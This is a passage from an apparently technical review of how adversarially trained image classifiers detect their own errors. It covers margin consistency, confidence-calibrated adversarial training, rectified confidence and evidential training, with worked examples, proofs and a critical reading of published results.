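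Robust training does not make confidence a better predictor of correctness on benign images. For each design, the ordinary network has the highest AUROC in the table, though ordinary and robust networks performed about equally over all the pairs. Under PGD, confidence ranks wrong answers above right ones on the ordinary networks, but ranks right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly on the robust networks.

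That near-perfect ranking calls for some caution, because it is odd for errors to be easier to detect under attack than on benign images. It also fits poorly with the results for Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, where rejecting low-confidence answers raised accuracy under PGD only from 53.58% to 57.23%. If their threshold rejected 5% of the correct answers, it accepted about 82% of the wrong ones. With an AUROC above 0.96, a threshold that rejected 5% of the correct answers would normally reject far more of the wrong ones.

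One possible cause is that some attack software returns the original image when it can't change the answer. The correct answers in the test would then come from unaltered images and the wrong ones from altered images, which would make them much easier to separate. If that happened here, the PGD column partly measures how well confidence detects altered images. The contrast between ordinary and robust networks would remain, but 0.96 would overstate how well confidence identifies errors when every image has been altered.

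### Square Attack as an unfamiliar attack

Grabinski and colleagues conclude that a robust network's confidence can be used to reject wrong answers, even on adversarial inputs. This seems to conflict with their other conclusion, that robust networks perform about as weakly as ordinary ones on unfamiliar attacks such as Square Attack. They suspect that robust networks overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in training.

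The robust networks do slightly better on Square Attack than on PGD. Most of their lead over the ordinary networks disappears because the ordinary networks' scores rise, from 0.094 to 0.835 in one case and from 0.278 to 0.908 in the other. The result is weak evidence of overfitting, since the robust networks' own scores did not fall.

Square Attack's method probably explains the recovery. Grabinski and colleagues describe the attack as making random changes until the answer flips. Like smallest-change attacks, it therefore tends to produce wrong answers with low confidence.

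Square Attack was also weak in these tests. In the workshop version of the paper by Grabinski and colleagues, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks kept roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under it, whereas a strong attack would leave them with almost none. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the same attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 11.48%, while five robust networks kept between 42% and 61%. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't show how reliable a robust network's confidence would be under a strong attack of an unfamiliar kind.

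On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks' confidence was better on average than the ordinary networks' at separating right answers from wrong ones. It was worse on corruptions that change the colours, such as fog, brightness, contrast and saturation.

### Calibration after robust training

The same study reports that the mean calibration error on benign CIFAR-10 images was 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The first figure can't be the usual expected calibration error. For a bin of answers with average confidence c and accuracy a, the gap satisfies

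|c − a| ≤ c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a.

Averaged over all answers, this means that the calibration error is at most

(share wrong) × (mean confidence when wrong) + (share right) × (1 − mean confidence when right).

Most of the ordinary networks were right on about 95% of benign images, so the first term is at most 0.05. An error of 0.67 would require a mean confidence of 0.35 or less on the correct answers, but the paper describes these networks as highly confident.

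The paper's formula raises each gap to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root, but the value of p is not given. The usual measure uses p = 1. As p grows, the result approaches the largest gap at any confidence level, which could easily be 0.67 for an accurate network with a few confident errors. A large p may therefore explain that figure, but even if it doesn't, the two figures are not comparable with calibration errors from other studies.

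Studies with clearer definitions disagree on whether robust training improves calibration. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) measured calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using the standard measure with 15 bins. The error was 0.108 for networks trained against attacks that limited the change to each colour value, and 0.105 for networks trained against attacks that limited the overall size of the change. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.067 and 0.058. The paper concludes that both kinds of adversarial training substantially improve calibration on these images.

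Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 11 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with their ordinary counterparts. The adversarially trained networks had a slightly higher calibration error, 0.0068 compared with 0.0056, on a measure that combines two versions of the error, but the statistical support for the difference is weak. Across all 326 networks in the study, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. Hesse and colleagues note that the earlier evidence of improved calibration came from one family of networks, ResNets, so the benefit may not extend to others.

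Newer work directly trains networks to give reliable uncertainty estimates. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that its version of CLIP had higher robust accuracy, lower calibration error and better error detection than earlier methods when tested under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 2/255. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a common benchmark for rejection by adversarially trained networks, which had received little systematic study.

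### Margin consistency

The output of a robust network may indicate how easily the input can be attacked, as well as whether the answer is wrong. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the inputs that are easiest to attack tend to have poorly calibrated predictions. Measuring how easy an input is to attack normally requires a search for the smallest change that flips the answer. This search is too slow to run on every image a deployed system receives, whereas the logit margin is available as soon as the network has classified the image.

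Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, asked when the logit margin can replace the search. Write d_in(x) for the input margin of an image x and d_out(x) for its logit margin. They call a network *margin-consistent* if, for any two images,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

The input margin and the logit margin rank all images in the same order. Suppose three images have input margins of 4/255, 9/255 and 12/255 and logit margins of 0.8, 2.1 and 3.0. At a budget of 8/255, only the first image is fragile, and a logit margin threshold of 1 flags only that image. If the first two images swapped logit margins, any threshold that flagged the fragile image would also flag the second one.

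Ngnawé and colleagues state a theorem that generalises the example: a threshold on the logit margin can separate fragile from non-fragile images perfectly, at every budget, if and only if the network is margin-consistent. Strictly, separation needs slightly less than their definition demands. The exact condition is that an image with a larger input margin always has a larger logit margin:

if d_in(x₁) > d_in(x₂), then d_out(x₁) > d_out(x₂).

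**The condition is sufficient.** Given any finite set of images and any budget ε, an image is fragile if its input margin is at most ε. Every non-fragile image therefore has a larger input margin than every fragile one and, by the condition, a larger logit margin. If the threshold λ is the largest logit margin among the fragile images, all the fragile images are at or below λ and all the others are above it. If no image is fragile, any λ below the smallest logit margin works.

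**The condition is necessary.** If it fails, some pair has d_in(x₁) > d_in(x₂) but d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂). For ε = d_in(x₂), x₂ is fragile and x₁ is not. Any threshold that flags x₂ must be at least d_out(x₂), and therefore at least d_out(x₁), so it also flags x₁ and cannot separate the two.

This definition differs from the published one in how it handles ties. Two images with the same input margin but different logit margins violate the published definition, but this is harmless because, at any budget, either both images are robust or neither is. The published proof that separation implies margin consistency omits this case. Exact ties should be rare in practice, so the experiments are unaffected.

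### How closely the two margins agree

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 robustly trained networks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images with the smallest-change attack from AutoAttack. An attack can only overestimate this margin, since a smaller change may exist. As a check, they compared the share of images classified correctly with an estimated margin above 8/255 to robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

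Kendall's rank correlation τ measures how well the two margins agree. It is the share of image pairs that they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The highest reported value is 0.86, which means the margins agree on 93% of pairs. The table gives the detection results at 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The last column shows how many non-fragile images a threshold wrongly flags if it catches 95% of the fragile ones.

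| Networks | Kendall's τ | AUROC for fragility | Non-fragile images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.930–0.979 | 13–33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.944–0.980 | 12–30% |
| 5 on ImageNet | 0.63–0.78 | 0.910–0.963 | 25–36% |
| First exception on CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| Second exception on CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |

These AUROCs measure how well the logit margin separates fragile from non-fragile answers, so they aren't comparable with AUROCs for detecting errors. In the CIFAR-10 network with the highest correlation, 80.24% of answers on benign images are correct and 51.06% stay correct under attack. Out of 10,000 answers, 2,918 are correct but fragile and 1,976 are wrong. Even if every wrong answer were fragile, about 60% of the answers flagged by a perfect fragility detector would be correct.

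The threshold has to be set separately for each network. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the logit margin threshold that caught 95% of fragile images ranged from 1.20 to 11.04, so an image with a margin of 3 would be classed as robust on one network and fragile on another.

Both exceptions come from training methods that try to enlarge input margins directly. That may partly explain why they failed, but a network trained with the first method to resist input changes of limited overall size had a correlation of 0.66. Robust accuracy doesn't explain the failures, since one exception had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, higher than most of the networks that passed.

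For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues developed a substitute for the logit margin. They estimated the input margins of 5,000 training images and trained a small network to predict them from the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. On the first network, the substitute raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 and the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.885. On the second, it raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.62 and the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.937. The substitute requires the hidden-layer activations, so someone who sees only the outputs can't use it.

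### Why equal logit margins can hide different fragility

An image's distance from the decision boundary depends on its logit margin and on how fast that margin can fall as the image changes. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) gives a theorem in which the ratio of the margin to the network's local steepness controls the radius within which the answer stays the same.

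Suppose one image has a logit margin of 2, which an attacker can reduce by 0.2 for every 1/255 of change per colour value. The network's answer flips at a change of 10/255. Another image has a margin of 3, but the attacker can reduce it by 0.5 for every 1/255, so the answer flips at 6/255. The second image is more fragile despite its larger margin.

Margin consistency requires steepness to vary so little across images that the logit margin and the input margin rank them in the same order. A cap on steepness doesn't guarantee this. If the logit margin can fall by at most 0.5 per 1/255 of perturbation, a logit margin of 2 guarantees an input margin of at least 4/255. But the true input margin may be 10/255, as in the example, so a small logit margin doesn't prove fragility.

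Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that robust training often has this effect because it makes the network roughly preserve distances. Near the decision boundary, moving an image twice as far would then move its representation in the last hidden layer about twice as far. In line with this, they found that the input margin correlated with the distance that the smallest successful attack moved the representation, and that this distance correlated with the logit margin. They warn that very long training might weaken the effect, because it pulls each class's representations towards a single point.

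A follow-up, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to medicine. It classifies 143 microscope slides of lung tumours into five subtypes and gives slides with small logit margins more weight in training. It reports rank correlations between the logit margin and the distance to the decision boundary in the last hidden layer, of 0.88 on training data and 0.64 on validation data. The logits are a linear function of that layer, so this distance is a logit difference divided by a constant for each pair of classes. A high correlation is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the logit margin tracks the smallest change to the slide image that would change the prediction.

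### Estimating robust accuracy from a few attacked images

Margin consistency also offers a cheaper way to estimate a network's robust accuracy on a large test set:

1. Choose a small random subset, for example 500 of the 10,000 images, and estimate their input margins with an attack.
2. Find the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy of this subset.
3. Run the network once on every test image, and count the correct answers whose logit margin is above the threshold.

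On the margin-consistent networks, the estimates were close to the robust accuracy listed on RobustBench. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points in most cases. The estimates were poor on the two exceptions.

The saving may be smaller than it looks. The simplest alternative is to attack 300 random images and report the share that stay correct. If the true robust accuracy is near 50%, chance makes that estimate wrong by about 2.3 points on average. The logit margin is more useful for choosing which images to test with a slow attack or a formal proof, a use that Ngnawé and colleagues also suggest.

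### When the input may already be under attack

The correlations above come from unaltered test images. A deployed system may instead receive x′, a version of the original image x that an attacker has changed by at most ε. If the attack succeeds, the network is right on x and wrong on x′. Undoing the attack restores the right answer with a change of at most ε, so the input margin at x′ is at most ε. Therefore, if the input margin at x′ exceeds ε, the network gives the same answer on x as on x′.

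*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds an attack detector on this reasoning. If the network's steepness has a known limit, an attack with a fixed budget can't push the logit margin beyond a certain value, so a larger margin rules out a successful attack. An ordinary network is so steep that this limit on the margin is of little use. For example, the PGD attack on the cat photograph ended with dog ahead of cat by 8.

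An answer with a large input margin can still be wrong, because the network may have been wrong on the original image. Suppose it mistakes a photograph of a dog for a cat, and no change smaller than 20/255 would alter that answer. After any attack of up to 8/255, the answer is still cat, with an input margin of at least 12/255, so the wrong answer passes the test whether or not anyone attacked the image.

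The user also sees only the logit margin, which is an imperfect guide to the input margin even on benign images. An attacker can look for a wrong answer in a region where the logit margin changes unusually fast, so that it is large even though the boundary is less than 8/255 away. Ngnawé and colleagues left such attacks to future work, but they did check the logit margins of the attacked images they had generated to estimate input margins. The 99th percentile of these logit margins ranged from 0.01 to 1.64 across networks, and was well below the detection threshold for each network. But the attack that produced the images stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, so we would expect small logit margins. The check therefore provides little evidence about attacks that continue past the boundary, and none about attacks that deliberately enlarge the margin.

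The argument also depends on knowing the attacker's budget. An attacker who changes colour values by 12/255 can produce a wrong answer with an input margin of 10/255, and that answer passes a test designed for 8/255.

Finally, the test rejects many correct answers under attack, because even a failed attack can move the image up to 8/255 closer to the boundary. A correct answer keeps an input margin above 8/255 after every such attack only if the original image had a margin above 16/255. The share of images that meet this requirement is the network's robust accuracy at twice the budget, which is usually much lower than the leaderboard figure.

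## Training a network to report its own correctness under attack

The robustly trained networks considered so far were trained only to classify, so any information their confidence or logit margin gave about errors was a by-product. Designers can also train a network to indicate when it is likely to be wrong. *Confidence-calibrated adversarial training* changes the output the network is trained to produce on attacked images. *Rectified confidence* keeps the original target and adds a small second network that learns to correct the classifier's confidence.

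### A target that fades with distance

Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give the true label with full confidence on every attacked image within a limit on the size of the change. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) argue in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that this behavior can't be sensibly extended beyond the limit. The network stays confident there, so an attacker can often find confident errors by going just past the limit or by using changes limited under a different measure of size.

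Their method demands certainty only on the unaltered image. As an attack moves the image away from the original, the target moves from the true label towards a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. If ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value, the target is

λ × (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) × (1/K, …, 1/K),

where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

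The exponent ρ sets how quickly the target approaches a uniform distribution as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. For the cat photograph, with three classes and a maximum perturbation of 8/255, the targets are as follows.

| Largest change | λ | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/255 | 0.263 | 0.509 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 2/255 | 0.056 | 0.371 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
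| 4/255 | 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Each round of training has four steps.

1. Take a batch of images and leave half of them unaltered.
2. For each of the others, search within the budget for the change that gives some wrong class the highest probability.
3. Compute λ from the size of that change, and from λ the target.
4. Update the network with the cross-entropy loss, using the true labels for the unaltered half and the faded targets for the attacked half.

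The search in step 2 looks for confident errors, so training concentrates on errors that a confidence threshold would accept. Ordinary PGD instead lowers the probability of the true class. With ten classes, that can produce an error whose probability is spread over several wrong classes, which the threshold would reject.

Stutz and colleagues use a small example to show why the faded target should reduce accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, exactly ε apart, with different labels, and the first occurs 70% of the time. An attacker can turn either into the other. In ordinary adversarial training, the rarer input therefore has its own label with weight 0.3 and the other label with weight 0.7. The network learns the more common input's label for both inputs and is wrong 30% of the time. With the faded target, when an input is moved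 by the full ε, its target is split equally between the two labels. The rarer input's own label then receives 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 of the weight, so the network makes no errors on benign inputs. Photographs of different classes are rarely this close together, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is little guide to the size of the effect.

### Results on unfamiliar attacks

After training, the network rejects answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of correct answers on ordinary inputs. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6.

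An image counts as a failure if any attack finds a version of it that the network misclassifies and accepts. The error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of images with at least one accepted version, so rejecting an attacked image does not count as an error. The researchers ran seven attacks with up to 50 restarts and kept the worst result for each image. Most of these attacks raise the confidence in a wrong class, so they can push an image past the acceptance threshold as well as change the predicted class.

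The table compares the method with ordinary adversarial training on the same half-and-half mix of images. Both methods trained the network only against changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is slightly less than 8/255. The figures are error rates after rejection, in percent.

| Test inputs | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, faded target | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, faded target |
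|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Each value changed by up to 0.03 (the training attack) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Each value changed by up to 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Root of the summed squared changes up to 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Sum of the changes up to 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| At most 10 pixels changed | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
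| Three-pixel border changed freely | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The faded target helps most against attacks whose size is measured differently from that of the training attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack of the same kind as in training but with twice the size limit produces an error rate above 90% with both the faded target and adversarial training. The faded target also does slightly worse than adversarial training on the attack that both trained against. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on benign and attacked images, had an error rate of only 43.5% on that attack, though with a network about ten times larger.

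Stutz and colleagues also started from random noise and searched nearby for inputs that the network would classify with high confidence. The CIFAR-10 network trained with the faded target accepted none of these inputs, while the adversarially trained one accepted 75%.

On benign CIFAR-10 images, the threshold reduced the error rate from 10.1% to 6.7% with the faded target, from 16.6% to 15.5% with adversarial training, and from 8.3% to 7.4% for an ordinary network. If each threshold rejected the full 1% of correct answers, it caught about 37% of the errors with the faded target, 9% with adversarial training, and 13% for the ordinary network. So at this strict threshold, the faded target improves error detection even without an attacker.

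The error rate under attack depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches. On SVHN, the error rate with the faded target was 23.6% under the best single attack run and 39.1% in the worst case over all 84 runs. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. When a longer search makes this much difference, a stronger one may find more errors, and later adaptive attacks did find more.

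### The cost of doubting every changed image

The faded target depends on how much the image has been changed, not on whether the network can still classify it. An image changed by 4/255 gets an almost uniform target even if the network would still have classified it correctly. The method therefore trains confidence as a detector of attacks more than of errors.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) measured one consequence on handwritten digits. A network trained with the faded target rejected only 1.82% of benign test images. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, a twentieth of the attack budget of 0.4. Under the usual measures, rejecting any attacked image counts as a success, so these rejections don't lower the network's score. The paper gives the example of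 a car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to step in.

Pang and colleagues tested how well confidence separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 images attacked with 100 rounds of PGD. The AUROC was 0.637 with the faded target and 0.768 with ordinary adversarial training. We would expect this if the faded target lowers confidence on right and wrong attacked answers alike. The faded target also had a lower AUROC on benign images (0.806 against 0.857), so its advantage at Stutz and colleagues' strict threshold doesn't extend to the whole ranking.

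In a later thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022), Stutz presents the method as a form of uncertainty estimation and cautions that even robust models give no guarantee of safe use. To obtain a guarantee, he uses *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

### True confidence

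Pang and colleagues start from *true confidence*, the probability that the network gives to the true class. Nobody can compute it when the network is in use. It equals ordinary confidence when the answer is right and is lower when the answer is wrong. For the cat photograph with attacked logits of 2.4, 2.6 and −1, the network answers dog with confidence 0.54, and the true confidence is 0.44. After the longer attack, with logits of 0, 8 and −1, confidence rises to 0.9995 and true confidence falls to 0.0003.

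Among answers with confidence above 1/2, true confidence always separates right answers from wrong ones. To prove this, let c > 1/2 be the confidence.

- If the answer is right, the true class is the predicted class, so the true confidence is c, which is above 1/2.
- If the answer is wrong, the true class has to share the remaining probability with all the other classes, so the true confidence is at most 1 − c, which is below 1/2.

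The cause of the error, whether an attack, a blurred image or an ordinary mistake, makes no difference. The separation can fail without the condition c > 1/2. For example, a ten-class network might be right on one image with confidence 0.40, and wrong on another with confidence 0.46 and true confidence 0.44. The wrong answer then has the higher true confidence.

The result cannot be used directly, because it requires the true label, and anyone who has the label can compare it with the network's answer. Pang and colleagues use true confidence as a training target. If a network could learn to predict true confidence from the image, its prediction would give the same separation.

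### Learning to predict it

Confidence already equals true confidence on every right answer, so Pang and colleagues only try to learn the correction. An auxiliary network A takes the image's representation in the classifier's last hidden layer and returns a number between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

R(x) = confidence × A(x).

The ideal value of A is the true confidence divided by the confidence. Because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, this is

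A*(x) = exp(z_y − z_ŷ),

where y is the true class and ŷ the predicted one. On a right answer, A* is 1. For the attacked cat photograph with logits of 2.4, 2.6 and −1, it is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and multiplying the confidence of 0.54 by 0.82 gives the true confidence of 0.44.

For an 18-layer residual network, A reduces 512 hidden values to 256 and then to one. It therefore uses more than the logits, though users of the finished system get its result as one extra output. A adds about 1% to the training time.

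The classifier and A train together on attacked images. The total loss is the usual classification loss plus

−T log R − (1 − T) log(1 − R),

where T is the true confidence, which the programmer can compute because training images have labels. For a single image, this is lowest at R = T. The programmer treats T as a fixed number during each update. Otherwise the training could also reduce the loss by altering the classifier's probabilities, which would pull them away from the true probabilities of the classes. When the answer is right, the programmer also holds the confidence inside R fixed, so that training doesn't concentrate on images that are already easy.

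The loss is much more sensitive to some errors than to others. If A returns 1 for the cat photograph with a true confidence of 0.44, the loss is 0.706, barely above its minimum of 0.687. If A returns 1 after the longer attack, the loss is about 7.7, far above its minimum of close to 0. Robustly trained networks rarely make errors of the second kind under a limited attack, so many of the errors A should detect give it only a weak training signal.

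### When the prediction is imperfect

No trained network matches A* exactly. Pang and colleagues therefore allow an error ξ, at least 0 and below 1. They say that A has error ξ at an input if at least one of two conditions holds there:

- A differs from A* by at most ξ/2.
- A and A* differ by a factor of at most 2/(2 − ξ).

If A has error ξ at an input and the confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), the theorem guarantees that the rectified confidence is above 1/2 if the answer is right and below 1/2 if it is wrong.

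For a right answer, A* is 1, and either condition implies that A is at least 1 − ξ/2. Therefore

R ≥ c(1 − ξ/2) > (1/(2 − ξ)) × ((2 − ξ)/2) = 1/2.

For a wrong answer, the true confidence is at most 1 − c. Under the first condition,

R ≤ (1 − c) + cξ/2 = 1 − c(1 − ξ/2) < 1/2.

Under the second condition,

R ≤ (1 − c) × 2/(2 − ξ) < 2(1 − ξ)/(2 − ξ)²,

and the last expression is at most 1/2 because 4(1 − ξ) ≤ (2 − ξ)².

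With ξ = 0.1, the confidence must exceed 1/1.9, or 0.526, and A may be off by 0.05. A right answer just above the threshold has a rectified confidence of at least 0.526 × 0.95, or 0.5. The attacked cat photograph passes the threshold with a confidence of 0.54. Its ideal correction is 0.82, so A returns at most 0.87, and the rectified confidence is at most 0.47. A rule that accepts values above 1/2 therefore rejects this wrong answer.

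If A instead returns 1 for this photograph, the rectified confidence stays at 0.54 and the rule accepts the wrong answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an error that large corresponds to ξ = 0.36, for which the theorem requires a confidence above 0.61.

The theorem therefore assumes most of what a user would like to know. A must already be accurate at the given input, and checking this requires A*, which depends on the true label. This is clearest when we divide the logits by a temperature close to 0. Confidence then approaches 1 for every answer, so A* approaches 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. An error of less than 1/2 in A then means only that A is on the correct side of 1/2. In this limit, the theorem shows only that a correctness predictor separates right answers from wrong ones wherever its predictions are correct.

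Pang and colleagues answer that a user doesn't need to know ξ for each input. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, for instance, the theorem covers every accepted input at which ξ is below 2 − 1/0.6, or 0.33. The separation holds for all inputs that meet this condition, though their share is unknown. They report that it held for only about half of the attacked images. They also suggest that the theorem stops an attacker from fooling the answer and the rectified confidence together, but that is true only where A stays accurate, and an attacker can look for inputs where it doesn't.

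They also estimate how hard it is to make A accurate. To reach ξ = 0.1, we can divide the range from 0 to 1 into 20 intervals of width 0.05 and have the network predict which one contains A*, which is a classification task with 20 classes. A network design that is 90% accurate on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 might be 70% accurate on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so they expect A to have the required accuracy on about 70% to 90% of test images. This estimate is rough, because score intervals are not like kinds of object and the number of classes is a poor measure of difficulty. It also applies only to ordinary test images. They compare making A accurate at every point an attacker can reach to training a classifier with proven robustness.

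### A small gain beside a large gap

Pang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network under the PGD-10 attack, using thresholds that rejected at most 5% of correct answers (TPR-95). Rejecting answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 53.58% on all inputs to 57.23% on those accepted, while rejecting them by true confidence would have raised it to 88.75%. If both thresholds rejected the full 5% of correct answers, the confidence threshold caught about 18% of the errors and the true-confidence threshold about 86%.

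The learned score closed very little of this gap. The next table compares the confidence of a network with ordinary adversarial training to the rectified confidence of a network trained to produce it. The attacks ran for 100 rounds from ten starting points and targeted only the classifier.

| CIFAR-10 images | TPR-95 accuracy, confidence | TPR-95 accuracy, rectified | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, rectified |
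|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 86.52% | 86.91% | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 57.30% | 58.21% | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 34.77% | 35.32% | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| PGD, overall size limited to 128/255 | 69.10% | 70.24% | 0.783 | 0.796 |

The gain is consistent but small, and part of it comes from better classification rather than error detection. Under PGD-10, the network trained for rectified confidence was right on 54.40% of images before any rejection, about 0.8 points more than the ordinary adversarially trained network. Rejecting images by rectified confidence raised its accuracy to 58.39%, which corresponds to catching about 19% of the errors. One row of the results appears to show plain confidence doing slightly better on this network, with 58.49% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.777 compared with 0.776. If so, the extra loss improved the classifier's own confidence, and there is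 no benefit to using rectified confidence instead.

Rectified confidence still did better than most competing methods. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes an earlier design that trains a classifier together with a separate output that accepts or rejects each input, aiming to accept a chosen share of them. When Pang and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, its AUROC under the 100-round attack at 8/255 was 0.730, below that of plain confidence. Scores based on the density or geometry of hidden representations reached at most 0.660. The largest improvement came on benign images, where adding rectified confidence to a network trained with Stutz and colleagues' faded target raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.909.

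The form of the loss suggests why there was so little to gain under attack. Some images look the same to the auxiliary network, and it has to give them all the same score. The loss is then lowest when that score equals their average true confidence. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are the true ones for such a group. The true class is class k in a share p_k of the cases, and in those cases the true confidence is p_k. The average is therefore

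p_1² + … + p_K².

Anyone can compute this quantity from the output. It ranks inputs in the same order as the Doctor score, which did almost exactly as well as confidence in Shin and Kim's tests. Pang and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network was well calibrated, so the auxiliary network could improve on confidence only by finding signs of error in the hidden layer that the classifier had not used. It had the same training images to learn from as the classifier.

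Most of the gap of about 30 points between confidence and true confidence comes from knowing the correct label, so the gap is not evidence that a better auxiliary network could recover much of it. To predict a low true confidence on a wrong answer, the network must find evidence for another class that the classifier missed.

Rejection appeared to work far better against AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack. It raised the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network with rectified confidence from 48.62% to 84.32%. Pang and colleagues explain that the AutoAttack software returns the original image whenever it can't change the network's answer. The same problem may have inflated Grabinski and colleagues' AUROCs for robustly trained networks.

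### Accuracy and ranking in newer networks

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compares six established kinds of adversarial training under identical conditions and adds a seventh, *evidential adversarial training*. In the new method, the network returns a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the numbers α_1, …, α_K, and the probability of class k is α_k divided by their sum. The α values (8, 3, 1) and (80, 30, 10) give the same probabilities, 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, but the total evidence is 9 in the first case and 117 in the second.

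During training, the attacker looks for the image change that most alters the logarithms of the α_k. One term of the loss rewards evidence for the true class on the benign image, and another penalises the change in the logarithms. If no logarithm changes by more than r, each α_k and their total change by a factor of at most exp(r), so no probability changes by a factor of more than exp(2r), which is 1.22 for r = 0.1. Training is meant to keep r small but doesn't guarantee any particular value.

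At test time the network rejects answers with high entropy. Entropy is computed from the probabilities alone and does not directly use the total amount of evidence, so any improvement in error detection comes from how training shapes those probabilities.

The paper's main measure, called AUGRC, is the chance that a randomly chosen answer is wrong and also scores above another randomly chosen answer. Lower is better. For a network with accuracy a,

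AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − a)².

The measure therefore mixes accuracy with ranking, and solving for the AUROC separates them. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with basic image augmentation, with AUGRC in percent. In weight perturbation, training also attacks the network's parameters. IKL-AT uses a revised TRADES penalty.

| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | AUROC under AutoAttack | AUROC on benign images |
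|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| With weight perturbation | 53.57% | 11.64 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| TRADES | 52.92% | 12.82 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 55.85% | 11.26 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 11.27 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Evidential | 55.38% | 10.70 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The paper concludes that higher robust accuracy doesn't reliably bring better ranking, and this is clearer in the separated figures. Plain adversarial training has the lowest robust accuracy in the table and the best ranking. Evidential training has the best AUGRC, but it ranks errors about as well as plain adversarial training. With two other kinds of augmentation, the two methods' AUROCs under AutoAttack are within 0.02 of each other. Evidential training adds almost four points of robust accuracy without the loss of ranking seen in TRADES and IKL-AT.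 AUROCs are again much higher under AutoAttack than on benign images, probably because the correct answers come from unaltered images.

Despite their high AUROCs, these networks couldn't answer many attacked inputs safely. In the paper's results with another kind of augmentation, TRADES with weight perturbation could answer 26% of inputs under AutoAttack while keeping the risk of error at 5%, and IKL-AT could answer 23%. Evidential training did better on this measure too.

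### Training the rejection rule itself

Making a classifier robust to attack doesn't automatically make its rejection score robust. *HALO* (2025) demonstrates this with a two-dimensional toy problem in which a network must classify familiar points and detect unfamiliar ones. Training on attacked familiar points protected only the classification, and training on attacked unfamiliar points protected only the detection. The network resisted both kinds of attack only after training on both kinds of attacked points.

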